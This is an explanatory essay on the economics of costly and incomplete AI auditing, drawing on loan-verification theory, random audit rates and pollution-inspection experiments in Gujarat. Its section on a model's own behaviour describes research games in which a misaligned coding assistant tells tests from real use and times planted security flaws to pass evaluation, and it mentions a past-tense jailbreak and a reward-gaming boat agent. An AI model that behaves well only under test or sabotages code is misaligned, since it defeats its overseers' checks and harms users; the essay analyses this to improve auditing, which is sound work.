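# Incomplete auditing of AI systems when verification is costly

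## What it costs to check an AI system, and when leaving a risk unchecked is efficient

An AI audit checks an AI system, or its developer's claims and practices, against stated criteria. Developers audit their own systems, and outside firms, researchers and government bodies also audit them. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. No audit covers everything, because a system that accepts almost any request can fail in more ways than anyone can list. Auditing also takes money, computing power and expert time, and it causes delays, which further limits how much can be checked.

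Other fields face the same limit. Tax authorities examine only some returns, and police forces investigate only some offences. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist George Stigler argued that because enforcement is costly, a society has to give up on complete enforcement and should seek as much compliance with a rule as it believes it can afford. Some checks on AI systems also cost more than they save. Identifying them requires estimating how likely a fault is, how reliably a test would detect it, how much damage the fault would do and who would bear that damage.

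### The terms and the costs

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user, often over long sessions and with access to the user's files and the internet. The agent might leak API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach other services), delete an important database or install a malicious package (examples from Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*). The company has to decide which faults to look for and how thoroughly to check for each.

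A company's verification cost is everything it spends to establish whether a claim about its AI agent is true. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in businesses, counts the fees for language models that grade outputs, the hours of human reviewers, the upkeep of test sets and the computing power for running tests. Hiring outside auditors adds the expense of giving them secure access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that a whole outside audit could cost from $300,000 to several million dollars a year.

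The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company that stops to test may lose the advantages of being first to market, such as customers who would find it inconvenient to switch later. They also concede that these advantages may be weak or absent, since later entrants can learn from the first company's mistakes.

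Coverage is the set of risks, systems or reports that an audit checks. Depth is how much evidence the audit gathers on each. A deeper check usually has a higher detection probability, the chance that it finds a fault that is present. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of depth for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The shallowest is a few weeks of testing in which auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. It can catch some mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. The deepest, which nobody can yet carry out, is continuous verification by several independent teams, with inspections of the hardware.

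Whatever checks and repairs the company chooses, some expected harm will remain, which is called residual risk. A developer can defend this risk in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The coverage rule

Suppose the coding agent has a certain fault with probability p, and that repairing the fault before release would avoid harm worth H. A check costs c and detects the fault with probability d if it is present. For simplicity, assume that repair costs nothing and that the check never raises a false alarm.

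If the company releases the agent without the check, the expected harm is p × H. If it buys the check, it finds and repairs the fault with probability p × d, and the expected harm drops to p × (1 − d) × H. The difference is what the check is worth, so the company should buy it when

p × d × H > c.

Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines it as the gain in expected utility that an ideal decision-maker gets from a signal, compared with the best choice available without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the fall in expected loss when someone uses the signal optimally. On either definition, a check whose result could not change any decision is worth nothing, however accurate it is. If the company has already decided to block every command that deletes a database, it gains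 nothing by testing whether the agent would issue one. A test is also worth nothing if the company would ignore the result when the agent failed.

The table applies the rule to three invented risks. The developer bears all the losses from risks A and B, through refunds, compensation and lost customers. Risk C also harms people who never bought the agent.

| | Risk A: leaked keys | Risk B: corrupted billing records | Risk C: malicious package that spreads |
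|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the fault exists (p) | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Detection probability (d) | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Harm to the developer | $2m | $5m | $1m |
| Harm to outsiders | none | none | $50m |
| Cost of the check (c) | $50,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Worth of the check to the developer | $160,000 | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| Worth of the check to society | $160,000 | $2,500 | $306,000 |

The company buys the check for Risk A because it avoids $160,000 of expected harm, more than three times its price. The test misses one fault in five, which leaves an expected loss of $40,000. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the chance that the agent leaks keys from 10% to about 2%.

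Risk B involves a larger loss, but the company doesn't test for it. The test would cost $40,000 and save $2,500 on average. Even a perfect test would be worth only $5,000. This is efficient incompleteness, in which the company knows about a risk and could test for it, but is better off not doing so. *AI Assurance* warns that cleaning up after a failure costs far more than the evaluation that would have prevented it. That may well be true of Risk B, where the harm is 125 times the price of the test, but the comparison leaves out how rarely the failure happens and how often the test would miss it.

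The company can use the same arithmetic to decide how thoroughly to test. If it could raise the detection probability for Risk A from 80% to 95%, it would avoid a further $30,000 of expected harm, so it should pay up to $30,000 for the deeper test. *AI Assurance* similarly recommends running cheap automatic checks on everything and saving expensive grading for components that could produce unsafe output.

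Under the rule, risks that are not worth testing for separately can be worth testing for together. For example, separate tests for 200 unrelated faults, each as rare and as costly as Risk B, would cost $8m and save $500,000. A single month-long exercise in which skilled testers attack the agent might look for all 200 with the same detection probability, and at $400,000 it would be worth buying. A company that decides on each risk separately can therefore test too little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier developers mostly decide risk by risk under their safety frameworks, which often don't state how the individual judgements add up.

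### When outsiders bear the harm

For risk C, the private optimum, which is the amount of checking that is best for the party paying for it, differs from the social optimum, which is the amount that is best when everyone's gains and losses count. The check costs $100,000 and is worth only $6,000 to the developer, so the developer skips it. Counting everyone's losses, the check is worth $306,000, so it should be done. In expectation, skipping it leaves the developer $94,000 better off and society as a whole $206,000 worse off.

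The cause is third-party harm, which falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customer. Economists call this a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' occupants. Pedestrians can't bargain over the brakes as a buyer can, by paying less for the car or choosing another one.

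The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same market failure in AI and adds that incentives weaken further when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A malicious package that spreads from one machine to thousands closely fits that description.

The two optima differ only over a range of prices. If the check for Risk C cost less than $6,000, the developer would buy it unprompted. Above $306,000, even a planner who cared about everyone equally would skip it, despite the $50m of other people's money at stake. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reproduces this pattern in a toy calibration in which two agents share a team reward and can make a costly query. A self-interested agent and a planner both query at costs up to 0.10. Only the planner queries at 0.20, and neither does at 0.35. The script that produced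 these numbers was designed to have this structure, so they illustrate the logic but don't measure the size of the gap in real companies.

The size of the gap depends on how much the developer cares about outsiders' losses. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers in much of their analysis, but they call this a worst case and do not find it plausible, because the people who run and staff AI companies care about the effects of their products. Such a developer would put some weight on the $50m. In this example, it would buy the check once it counted about 31% of outsiders' losses as its own, whether out of conscience, fear for its reputation or legal liability.

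A developer may test too little even where all the harm falls on its own customers, because customers who cannot judge an agent's safety cannot reward it. Good tests also benefit people who did not pay for them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a company that builds a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, and keeps only a fraction α of the value that a valid benchmark creates for society. The company stops investing when α times the extra social value equals the extra cost, and since α is below one, it stops too early. Testing can also cost the developer more than it costs society. If a month of testing sends customers to an equally good and safe rival, the developer loses those sales but society loses little.

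The developer in the example may release its system too widely, as well as check it too little, because some of the harm falls on third parties. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm that does not bear the full loss from a security breach deploys at least as much capable AI as would be best for society, and may deploy more.

### Judging the decision before or after the event

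Suppose the company skips the $40,000 check for Risk B and the agent then corrupts a customer's billing records, at a cost of $5m. Skipping the check may still have been efficient, because efficiency depends on what the company knew, or could cheaply have found out, when it decided.

If 1,000 companies in the same position all buy the check, they spend $40m. About one of them has the fault, and the check misses it half the time, so the spending prevents $2.5m of harm on average. If none of them buys the check, they can expect about one $5m accident among them, and investigators who look only at the company that had it will compare a $40,000 check with a $5m loss.

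Accidents are still evidence about p. Ten accidents among the 1,000 companies would suggest a true probability near 1%, which makes the check worth $25,000, still less than it costs. Twenty would suggest 2% and a value of $50,000, and the companies should then start testing. A single accident is reason to re-examine the estimate, and if the company had no basis for its 0.1%, its mistake was relying on that figure.

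The outcome of skipping a check does not show whether skipping it was efficient. If a developer skips the check for Risk C, there is a 99% chance that the fault was never there, and the developer may cite a year without incident as proof of good judgement, even though the decision was inefficient when it was made. An audit can put the reasoning on record before anything goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues argue that firms adopting AI could use credible audits to demonstrate reasonable care in advance, instead of having to argue about it after an accident.

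### When nobody knows p or H

The table gives exact figures, but developers of AI systems often cannot estimate these quantities to within a factor of ten. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, and tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in use. In one case they cite, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. The detection probability is also uncertain, because some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

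Harm is no easier to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or missing for improbable, severe risks, so analysts rely on expert judgement, whose limits for frontier AI remain little studied. Some harms, such as discrimination, cannot be given a dollar figure. A numerical score can then create a false sense of precision, especially when a company uses it to divide a budget between different kinds of risk.

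A company can apply the rule without knowing p precisely, by calculating the probability at which a check breaks even. For Risk B, that probability is 1.6%. If every expert consulted puts p between 0.01% and 1%, the company can skip the check even though the estimates differ by up to a factor of a hundred. If some experts say 5%, the decision depends on which experts the company believes, and a small study to narrow the range may be worth more than the check itself.

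Uncertainty about H matters more, because an unlikely but very large harm can dominate the average. Suppose Risk B has a 99% chance of costing $5m and a 1% chance of costing $10bn. The average harm rises to about $105m, the check becomes worth about $52,000, and the company should buy it. Nearly all of that value depends on the guess of a 1% chance, which nobody can test.

The rule can't be applied to faults that nobody has thought of, because there is no p to put into it. Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their method tracks how often testing still turns up new kinds of failure and uses this to compute an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain one. They tried it on a collection of 5,001 real coding-agent sessions, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. On average it took 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. When they let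 a language model do most of the grading, the number of verified labels fell to 896 but the number of sessions rose to 8,943, which lowers the total cost if a verified label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a session.

A 10% limit is loose compared with the 0.1% of Risk B, and it counts a misnamed file and a wiped database as equal failures. Li and colleagues say that no amount of sampling can fix the second problem. If an event too rare to appear in any feasible test could cause unlimited harm, testing cannot set an upper bound on the expected harm, and p × d × H has no usable value.

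Safety engineers in other industries often work with fixed bands of risk. Under the principle known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", they refuse some risks outright, accept others as negligible, and reduce the rest as far as is reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier AI developers similarly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. They also find that developers apply these thresholds inconsistently and often leave out a safety margin for errors in the tests.

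## Lenders and borrowers: why checking only some reports can be optimal

The rule p × d × H > c assumes that the auditor cannot change p, the chance of a fault. That is reasonable for a software bug, which exists whether or not anyone plans to look for it, but less reasonable for a developer's report on its own system, because the developer may write something different if it expects a check. An audit can therefore be worthwhile even if it never finds a lie, because the prospect of it can lead the developer to report honestly. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how many such audits are enough, mostly for loans, insurance and taxes.

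### A loan that the lender rarely checks

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, wanted to explain why companies so often borrow by promising a fixed payment. Theory suggested that companies and investors would do better to share the risk, with larger payments after good years and smaller ones after bad years. His explanation is that finding out what kind of year a company had costs money, a problem economists call costly state verification.

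In his model, a borrower runs a project with an uncertain return. Both sides know how likely each return is, but only the borrower sees the actual figure. The lender can learn it only through an audit, which is always accurate but costs money. Before the project starts, the two sides agree which returns will lead to an audit and how much the borrower will pay in each case. Afterwards, the borrower chooses whether to ask for an audit.

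Townsend then works out which agreements a self-interested borrower would keep. Without an audit, the payment must be a fixed sum, because if it varied with the reported return, the borrower would always report the return with the smallest payment. With an audit, the payment and the cost of the audit must total less than the fixed sum, because otherwise the borrower would pay the fixed sum to avoid the audit.

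Many agreements meet both conditions, and they differ in which returns the lender audits. Townsend proves that under the best ones, the lender audits only returns below some cut-off, although his proof for a fixed audit cost also assumes that the lender is indifferent to risk. The result looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower repays the fixed sum unless the project does badly, in which case the borrower defaults, is audited and pays less. The same mathematics describes insurance with a deductible, where the insurer investigates only losses large enough for the policyholder to claim.

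Suppose a project is equally likely to return any amount between nothing and $4m, and an audit costs $50,000. The lender could ask for 43.75% of the return, or $875,000 on average, but it would have to audit every report, since the borrower could otherwise claim to have earned nothing. Now suppose the borrower instead owes a fixed $1m, and hands over the entire return if it is less than that. The lender still collects $875,000 on average, but it audits only reports below $1m, which occur a quarter of the time, so the average cost of auditing drops from $50,000 to $12,500.

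Auditing fewer reports saves money but leaves the borrower with more of the risk. Townsend's borrower dislikes risk, so the best contract balances insurance for the borrower against the cost of audits. In one of his examples, when audits are free, the lender audits every report and the borrower is fully insured. As audits become more expensive, the range of reports that are audited shrinks until the two sides no longer trade.

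### Checking at random

Under this contract, the lender audits every report of a low return. Townsend shows that this is wasteful, using a project with only two possible returns, high and low. A borrower who earned the high return but reported the low one would lose everything in the audit, so it strictly prefers to tell the truth. The lender can therefore save money by auditing slightly fewer than all of the low reports, without making a lie attractive. Townsend accepts this as a major criticism of his scheme.

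In 1989 the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png took the argument further by studying a tax authority and an insurer that can each observe a person's income at a cost. They found that in very general circumstances the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward people whose audits show they told the truth.

A short calculation gives the minimum rate of random checks. Suppose a developer gains g from a false report, for example by claiming to have run tests that it never ran. If an audit exposes the lie, the developer forfeits g and pays a fine F. If the auditor checks each report with probability a, a lie brings the developer (1 − a) × g − a × F on average. An honest report brings zero, so honesty is at least as good as lying when

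a ≥ g / (g + F).

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, apply the same condition to applicants for social services. They set the value of the benefit at 1 and the fine at c, so the expected gain from lying falls to zero when the audit probability reaches 1/(1 + c).

The table shows the minimum audit rate when a lie gains $1m and an audit costs $50,000. Its last column drops the assumption that audits are always accurate. If an audit exposes a lie with probability d, the condition becomes a × d ≥ g/(g + F).

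| Fine (F) | Share of reports to check | Cost for 100 reports | Share to check if audits expose only half of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9m | 10% | $500,000 | 20% |
| $1m | 50% | $2.5m | 100% |
| None | 100% | $5m | No share is enough |

The formula does not include the harm to outsiders. A false report that could cost the public $50m needs no more audits than a harmless one if the gain and the fine are the same. The harm matters when deciding whether honest reports are worth $500,000 or $2.5m.

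Rewards can substitute for fines. If the auditor pays R to each developer whose report turns out to be true, the minimum share falls to g/(g + F + R). With a fine of $1m and a reward of $500,000, the share falls from 50% to 40%. For every 100 reports, the regulator would save $500,000 on audits but pay out $20m in rewards, which it would probably have to recover through a flat fee on every developer.

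Larger fines let a lender audit less often. Townsend notes that if punishment had no limit, the lender would almost never need to audit. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Very large fines are also dangerous when auditors make mistakes, since an auditor who takes an error for a lie could bankrupt an honest company. Townsend's model leaves out this risk because its audits are never wrong.

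### When audits are expensive or limited in number

Fines are not always available. A company's head office, for example, doesn't usually fine a division for requesting too large a budget. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) study a manager who knows how much an investment is worth but wants to spend somewhat more than head office would. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause. The manager can spend anything up to the limit, or ask for an audit and receive the amount the facts justify. Halac and Yared prove that auditing everyone is never optimal, however cheap the audits. A manager with modest needs can't claim large ones without triggering an audit, so head office doesn't have to audit spending below the limit.

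When audits cost more, head office may do better to audit only mid-sized requests and approve the largest ones without an audit. Auditing mid-sized requests stops managers with small needs from exaggerating them, and head office saves the cost of auditing the largest requests. To keep managers with mid-sized needs from requesting the largest budgets, head office sets those budgets so high that even a manager who likes to overspend would not want one without a real need. Ahmadzadeh (2023), in *Costly state verification with ex post participation constraint*, finds a similar pattern in a related model, and adds that random inspections help when their cost is intermediate.

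Such a rule would probably suit AI badly. If developers asked permission for releases of different sizes, the rule could exempt the widest releases from checking, where outsiders have the most to lose. It would also require a regulator to approve releases it knew were too wide, just to keep other applicants honest.

A regulator may have a fixed number of audits instead of paying for each one. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, give the example of an agency that hands out carbon permits and has the staff to audit only some of the companies. In the best scheme, any company can take a basic allowance with no risk of an audit. Companies that ask for more go into a pool, and the agency audits some of them at random. An audited company gets what it asked for if its claim was true and nothing if it lied. The unaudited companies in the pool get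 less than they asked for, although they told the truth. This shortfall makes lying less profitable, so the agency needs fewer audits to deter it.

The audit rates in this scheme also follow from g/(g + F). Suppose the basic allowance is 100 permits, and a company that asks for more would get 200 if nobody audited it. A company that lies gains 100 permits if it isn't audited and loses the basic 100 if it is, so the agency must audit half of such requests. If a request would bring 125 permits without an audit, auditing one in five is enough. Brzustowski and Erlanson also show that as the number of companies grows, it stops mattering whether the agency has a fixed number of audits or pays for each one.

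The regulator also has to decide which reports to include in the draw. Estornell and colleagues study an agency that gives a benefit to applicants who score above a threshold. The best policy leaves out reports that must be true, given what the agency already knows, and audits all other plausible claims above the threshold with equal probability. If the agency checked some claims less often than others, liars would switch to those. Working out which reports must be true can take an impractical amount of computation.

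These policies make honesty a possible outcome, but there may be others. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that whenever applicants have several self-consistent ways to behave, they settle on the one that is worst for the auditor. Suppose 100 developers could claim a status worth $1m to each of them, only 20 deserve it, and the fine is $9m. If only those 20 claim it, slightly more than two audits keep everyone honest. But if all 100 claim it, two audits give each liar only a 2% chance of being caught, so lying is profitable. Das and colleagues prove that with ten audits or fewer, no policy can rule out this outcome. With more than ten, the regulator can prevent it by threatening to spend its whole budget on the claim if too many developers make it. The regulator would rarely have to carry out the threat, but it needs enough capacity to do so.

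Their model assumes a very large population of applicants, perfectly accurate audits, a regulator that commits to its policy in advance, and a penalty at least as large as the payment the liar claimed. Under those assumptions they reach several results:

- An algorithm can find a policy as close to the best as desired, in time that grows with the square of the number of possible reports. An exact best policy may not exist. In one of their examples, applicants are honest at any audit rate above 25%, but at exactly 25% they are indifferent and may all lie. A cautious regulator should therefore set its rate slightly above g/(g + F).
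- A regulator that doesn't know how many applicants deserve each payment can learn from repeated rounds. Its average loss, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks towards zero.
- If each audit has a price and there is no cap on their number, a regulator gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the reports. This holds as long as penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments.
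- If the penalty rises, the regulator can cut its audits in proportion without changing anyone's behaviour.

In the simulations, the best policy sometimes tolerates lies. When nearly everyone deserves the highest payment, paying it to everyone costs less than catching the few who don't. The policy that maximises social welfare tolerates more lying than the regulator's best policy. That result doesn't carry over to AI without further argument, because the measure of welfare counts only the regulator and the applicants. If false reports hurt outsiders, society might want more audits than the regulator would choose.

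### Contracts with gaps

In all these models, the two sides can write down in advance what happens after every possible report. Real contracts leave things out, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the instructions people give to AI systems also leave things out, for similar reasons. People drafting a contract can't foresee every circumstance, and they may decide that covering the rare ones isn't worth the effort. They also omit terms that would be too expensive to enforce or that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more.

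The AI counterpart of a contract is the reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle around targets that earned points, and it never finished the race. They call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conclude that designers should plan for an incomplete reward function.

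A regulator writing rules for developers has the same problem. It could require a developer to release only safe models, but nobody can verify that at reasonable cost. It can more easily require the developer to run certain tests and keep the records. Rules will therefore tend to cover what is cheap to check and miss some important risks.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that a human employee arrives with their own interests, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal. But when the reward function departs from what people want, the system may score well at their expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system "weakly strategic" and stress that it need not be especially advanced. In an AI audit, therefore, either the developer or the model could be in the borrower's position.

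### A developer's reports

Random audits keep a borrower honest only if the lender carries out the audits it announced, the penalty hurts, and the borrower can't tell in advance which reports the lender will check.

Committing to an audit policy is difficult because, if the policy works and every developer is honest, the auditor spends money and finds nothing. Pollrich (2017) explains in *Mediated audits* that once the report is in, the auditor no longer benefits from carrying out a costly audit. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether an auditor is following a random policy. In Ahmadzadeh's model, an inspector who cannot commit receives at most two distinct messages, however much the facts vary.

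A government can largely solve this problem for developers' reports. It can set by law the share of reports to be checked and choose which ones by public lottery. A salaried inspectorate also helps, because its staff cost the same whether or not they inspect. An auditor whom the developer hires and can replace is in a weaker position, because it may lose the next contract if it becomes known for thorough checks.

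Whether the penalty deters false reports depends on how much a developer gains from one. If a false report let a developer release a model months earlier and gain $1bn, a regulator that checked 10% of reports would need a fine of $9bn to deter it. Many developers could not pay that. The regulator could instead check half the reports and fine $1bn, or use other penalties, such as stopping sales of the model.

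Developers can't predict what will be checked if they must file their reports before the random draw and can't alter their records afterwards. But there are few frontier developers, so a regulator would do better to sample individual claims than companies. If a developer makes 100 claims, five of them false, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 42% chance of catching at least one false claim. The developer may also know which claims the auditors lack the skill to check, and the chance of detecting a false claim among those is close to zero.

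The argument therefore works best for claims about what a developer did, such as running 1,000 tests, which an auditor can check against server logs. Logs can't show how the model will behave next year. The developer may be sincerely wrong about that, and fines don't deter honest mistakes. If an auditor checks 10% of reports, which may be enough to discourage lies, 90% of the honest mistakes will go unexamined.

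### A model's own behaviour

Commitment is easier when the model itself is being audited, because a developer can program the checks to run automatically. The other two conditions are much more doubtful. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines them in a series of simple games. It assumes only that an AI system may behave as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it has desires or understanding.

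In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning it prefers to plant security flaws in the code it writes. If a misaligned assistant planted a flaw in 1% of tasks regardless of circumstances, passing all 1,000 tests would cut the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

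That figure no longer holds if the assistant can tell tests from real use. It can then write secure code in every test and plant flaws afterwards, so a clean result leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars contained software that detected a test and temporarily reduced emissions.

If the assistant can't tell tests from real use, tests regain much of their value. A misaligned assistant then has to choose a single rate of sabotage for both. If it gets nothing from honest work, its best choice is to plant a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in real use. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, so it is far weaker evidence than the first calculation suggested.

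In this game, the company penalizes the assistant by not releasing it, and how well that deters the assistant depends on what it would lose. According to the game's formula, if each honest task were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as a planted flaw, it would plant none. For real systems, nobody has a reliable way to measure what an outcome is worth to the system, or to establish that the system acts on such values. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but that deters the model only if it behaves as though it were trying to avoid those outcomes.

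A misaligned assistant that can only sometimes tell tests from real use can be nearly as damaging as one that always can. Suppose it can often recognize real use, but tests look ambiguous to it. It can then behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it knows the task is real. Kovařík and colleagues show that running more tests makes no difference in this situation. If the assistant can instead often recognize tests but not real use, its best opportunity to plant a flaw is an ambiguous task, and some of those tasks will be tests that catch it. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can already distinguish tests from real use, so a developer can't assume that a larger test set will help.

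A developer can keep a model from recognizing when it is being checked by reviewing a random sample of real sessions, drawn after they end, so that nothing in a session can reveal whether someone will review it. But by then the harm may have happened, and the reviewers may not notice it. In another of the games, the assistant can do harm that the evaluator can't distinguish from honest work, and a misaligned assistant then never chooses to be honest. Unless the threat of withdrawal changes what the model does, reviewing 10% of sessions will find at most about 10% of the bad ones, and the developer must again weigh p × d × H against the cost of the review.

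## Factory inspections in Gujarat: what more inspections achieved

Where a regulator sends its inspectors can matter more than how many inspections they carry out. Some of the best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a random group of factories. Compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly.

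### Twice as many inspections

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board can close a plant that breaks pollution limits, cut off its water and electricity, or order it to install equipment. But the board had too few inspectors to make all the visits the rules required. In 2008, the year before the experiment began, the average plant in the study received about 1.2 inspections, and roughly 40% of plants received fewer than the prescribed number.

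The experiment covered 960 highly polluting plants in three districts, nearly half of them in textiles. The researchers chose half of the plants at random for extra inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that each chosen plant was certain of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Officials could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

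The supplement to the 2018 paper reports air and water readings that the researchers took themselves at the end of the study. Without the extra inspections, about 61% of readings were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about eight points. Average pollution fell by only an estimated 0.016 standard deviations, with a margin of error about ten times as large.

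The small improvement came from plants close to the limit. Extra inspections made no detectable difference to the share of readings below twice the limit, and almost none to the share below five times the limit. The worst polluters, where a reduction would have done the most good, polluted about as much as before.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the result to poor targeting. The data give no sign that officials ignored what the extra inspections found. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from, and they treated the two groups alike after similar findings.

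### Who was already on the list

Before the experiment, officials chose which plants to visit, and they went most often to the ones they suspected. The extra visits therefore went largely to plants they had passed over, many of which had little to correct.

The invented list below shows how this affects the value of a visit. It assumes that an inspection always detects any serious violation and leads to its repair, that a second visit in the same year adds nothing, and that each visit costs $2,000.

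| Plant | Chance of a serious violation | Harm avoided if an inspector finds it | Worth of a visit | Total worth so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $50,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B | 60% | $30,000 | $18,000 | $58,000 |
| C | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $66,000 |
| D | 20% | $15,000 | $3,000 | $69,000 |
| E | 10% | $8,000 | $800 | $69,800 |
| F | 5% | $4,000 | $200 | $70,000 |

A regulator that can make two visits inspects plants A and B and avoids $58,000 of harm. If it drew two plants at random, it would avoid about $23,000 on average. If its budget doubles and it draws the two additional plants at random from the remaining four, it avoids another $6,000 on average, so twice as many inspections avoid only about 10% more harm. Choosing C and D instead would add $11,000.

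The regulator should stop after D, because a visit to E costs $2,000 and is worth $800. It could easily miss this if it looked at averages. Inspecting all six plants avoids $70,000 of harm for $12,000, which looks excellent, even though the last two visits cost more than they are worth.

Duflo and colleagues checked how closely the officials in Gujarat followed such a list, using their own pollution readings, which they had not shown to the regulator. In the year after the survey, plants in the comparison group received 1.4 inspections on average. Those emitting more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more than similar plants that complied. The overall pattern held after the researchers allowed for the regulator's own recent readings, so officials must also have used other signs of pollution.

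Weak follow-up also limits what a visit can achieve. The supplement's estimates imply that the regulator took no further action after about 70% of readings more than five times the limit, compared with about 85% of readings within the limit. A plant slightly over the limit faced little risk from a second or third visit.

### Chosen inspections against random ones

Duflo and colleagues built a model of the regulator and the plants to compare inspections chosen by officials with inspections assigned by lottery. In the model, officials see part of each plant's pollution and inspect more often where that part is high. Each plant already has equipment to reduce its emissions, but runs it only if doing so costs less than the penalties it expects to avoid. Those penalties depend on how often inspectors come and what they do when they find a violation.

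The researchers estimated the penalties by linking the inspections, warnings, closure orders and plants' responses in the regulator's files into sequences. In one sequence, the regulator closed a plant twice in nine months before it was satisfied with the repairs. Because the experiment assigned extra visits by lottery, the researchers could also estimate how much pollution falls when a plant runs its pollution-control equipment. Their main estimate is about half, though the data are consistent with anything from 13% to 74%.

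In Duflo and colleagues' model, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while the plants that officials expect to be dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

That factor of three is less certain than the experimental result, because the experiment never tested extra inspections chosen by officials. It depends on the model's assumption that plants anticipate how often inspectors will come and weigh the expected penalties against the cost of cutting pollution. Its direction is easier to believe, since the researchers' own readings confirm that dirtier plants received more visits.

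Officials managed this even though the estimates imply that they could see less than 2% of the variation in pollution between otherwise similar plants. In the supplement's simulations of 900 plants, a regulator that can see only 15% of the variation does best by concentrating its visits on the few plants with extreme warning signs, because a moderate sign means little. When the regulator can see 60%, a moderate sign is good evidence, and it should spread its visits over more plants, including some that could cut pollution cheaply.

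### Changing who hires the auditor

Outside auditors can also provide better information, if they tell the truth. The High Court of Gujarat had set up a system of environmental audits in which plants chose and paid the private firms that audited them (Greenstone 2013), so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a second, two-year experiment. It tested a different arrangement, in which auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid from a central pool, and other people rechecked some of their readings. The two experiments overlapped. Of the 960 plants in the inspection study, 473 were eligible for the auditor study, and 233 of those received the new arrangement.

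Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. The new arrangement made their reports more truthful. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the study, falsely favourable reports were 80% less common, and factories with independent auditors improved their performance over time.

The supplement to the inspection study suggests that the improvement came from reducing the most extreme readings. Among plants without extra inspections, the new auditing arrangement raised the share of readings within the limit by 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It also raised the share below ten times the limit by 1.7 points. Since only 2.5% of readings had been above that level, this would remove about two-thirds of them. This pattern is the opposite of what extra inspections produced, but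 the evidence is weak because the result is one of several comparisons and is only just distinguishable from chance.

The reform changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. A regulator that copied only the central pool might get less accurate reports than the full reform produced. Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to the International Growth Centre, a research body that supported the project.

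### Better targeting of American workplaces

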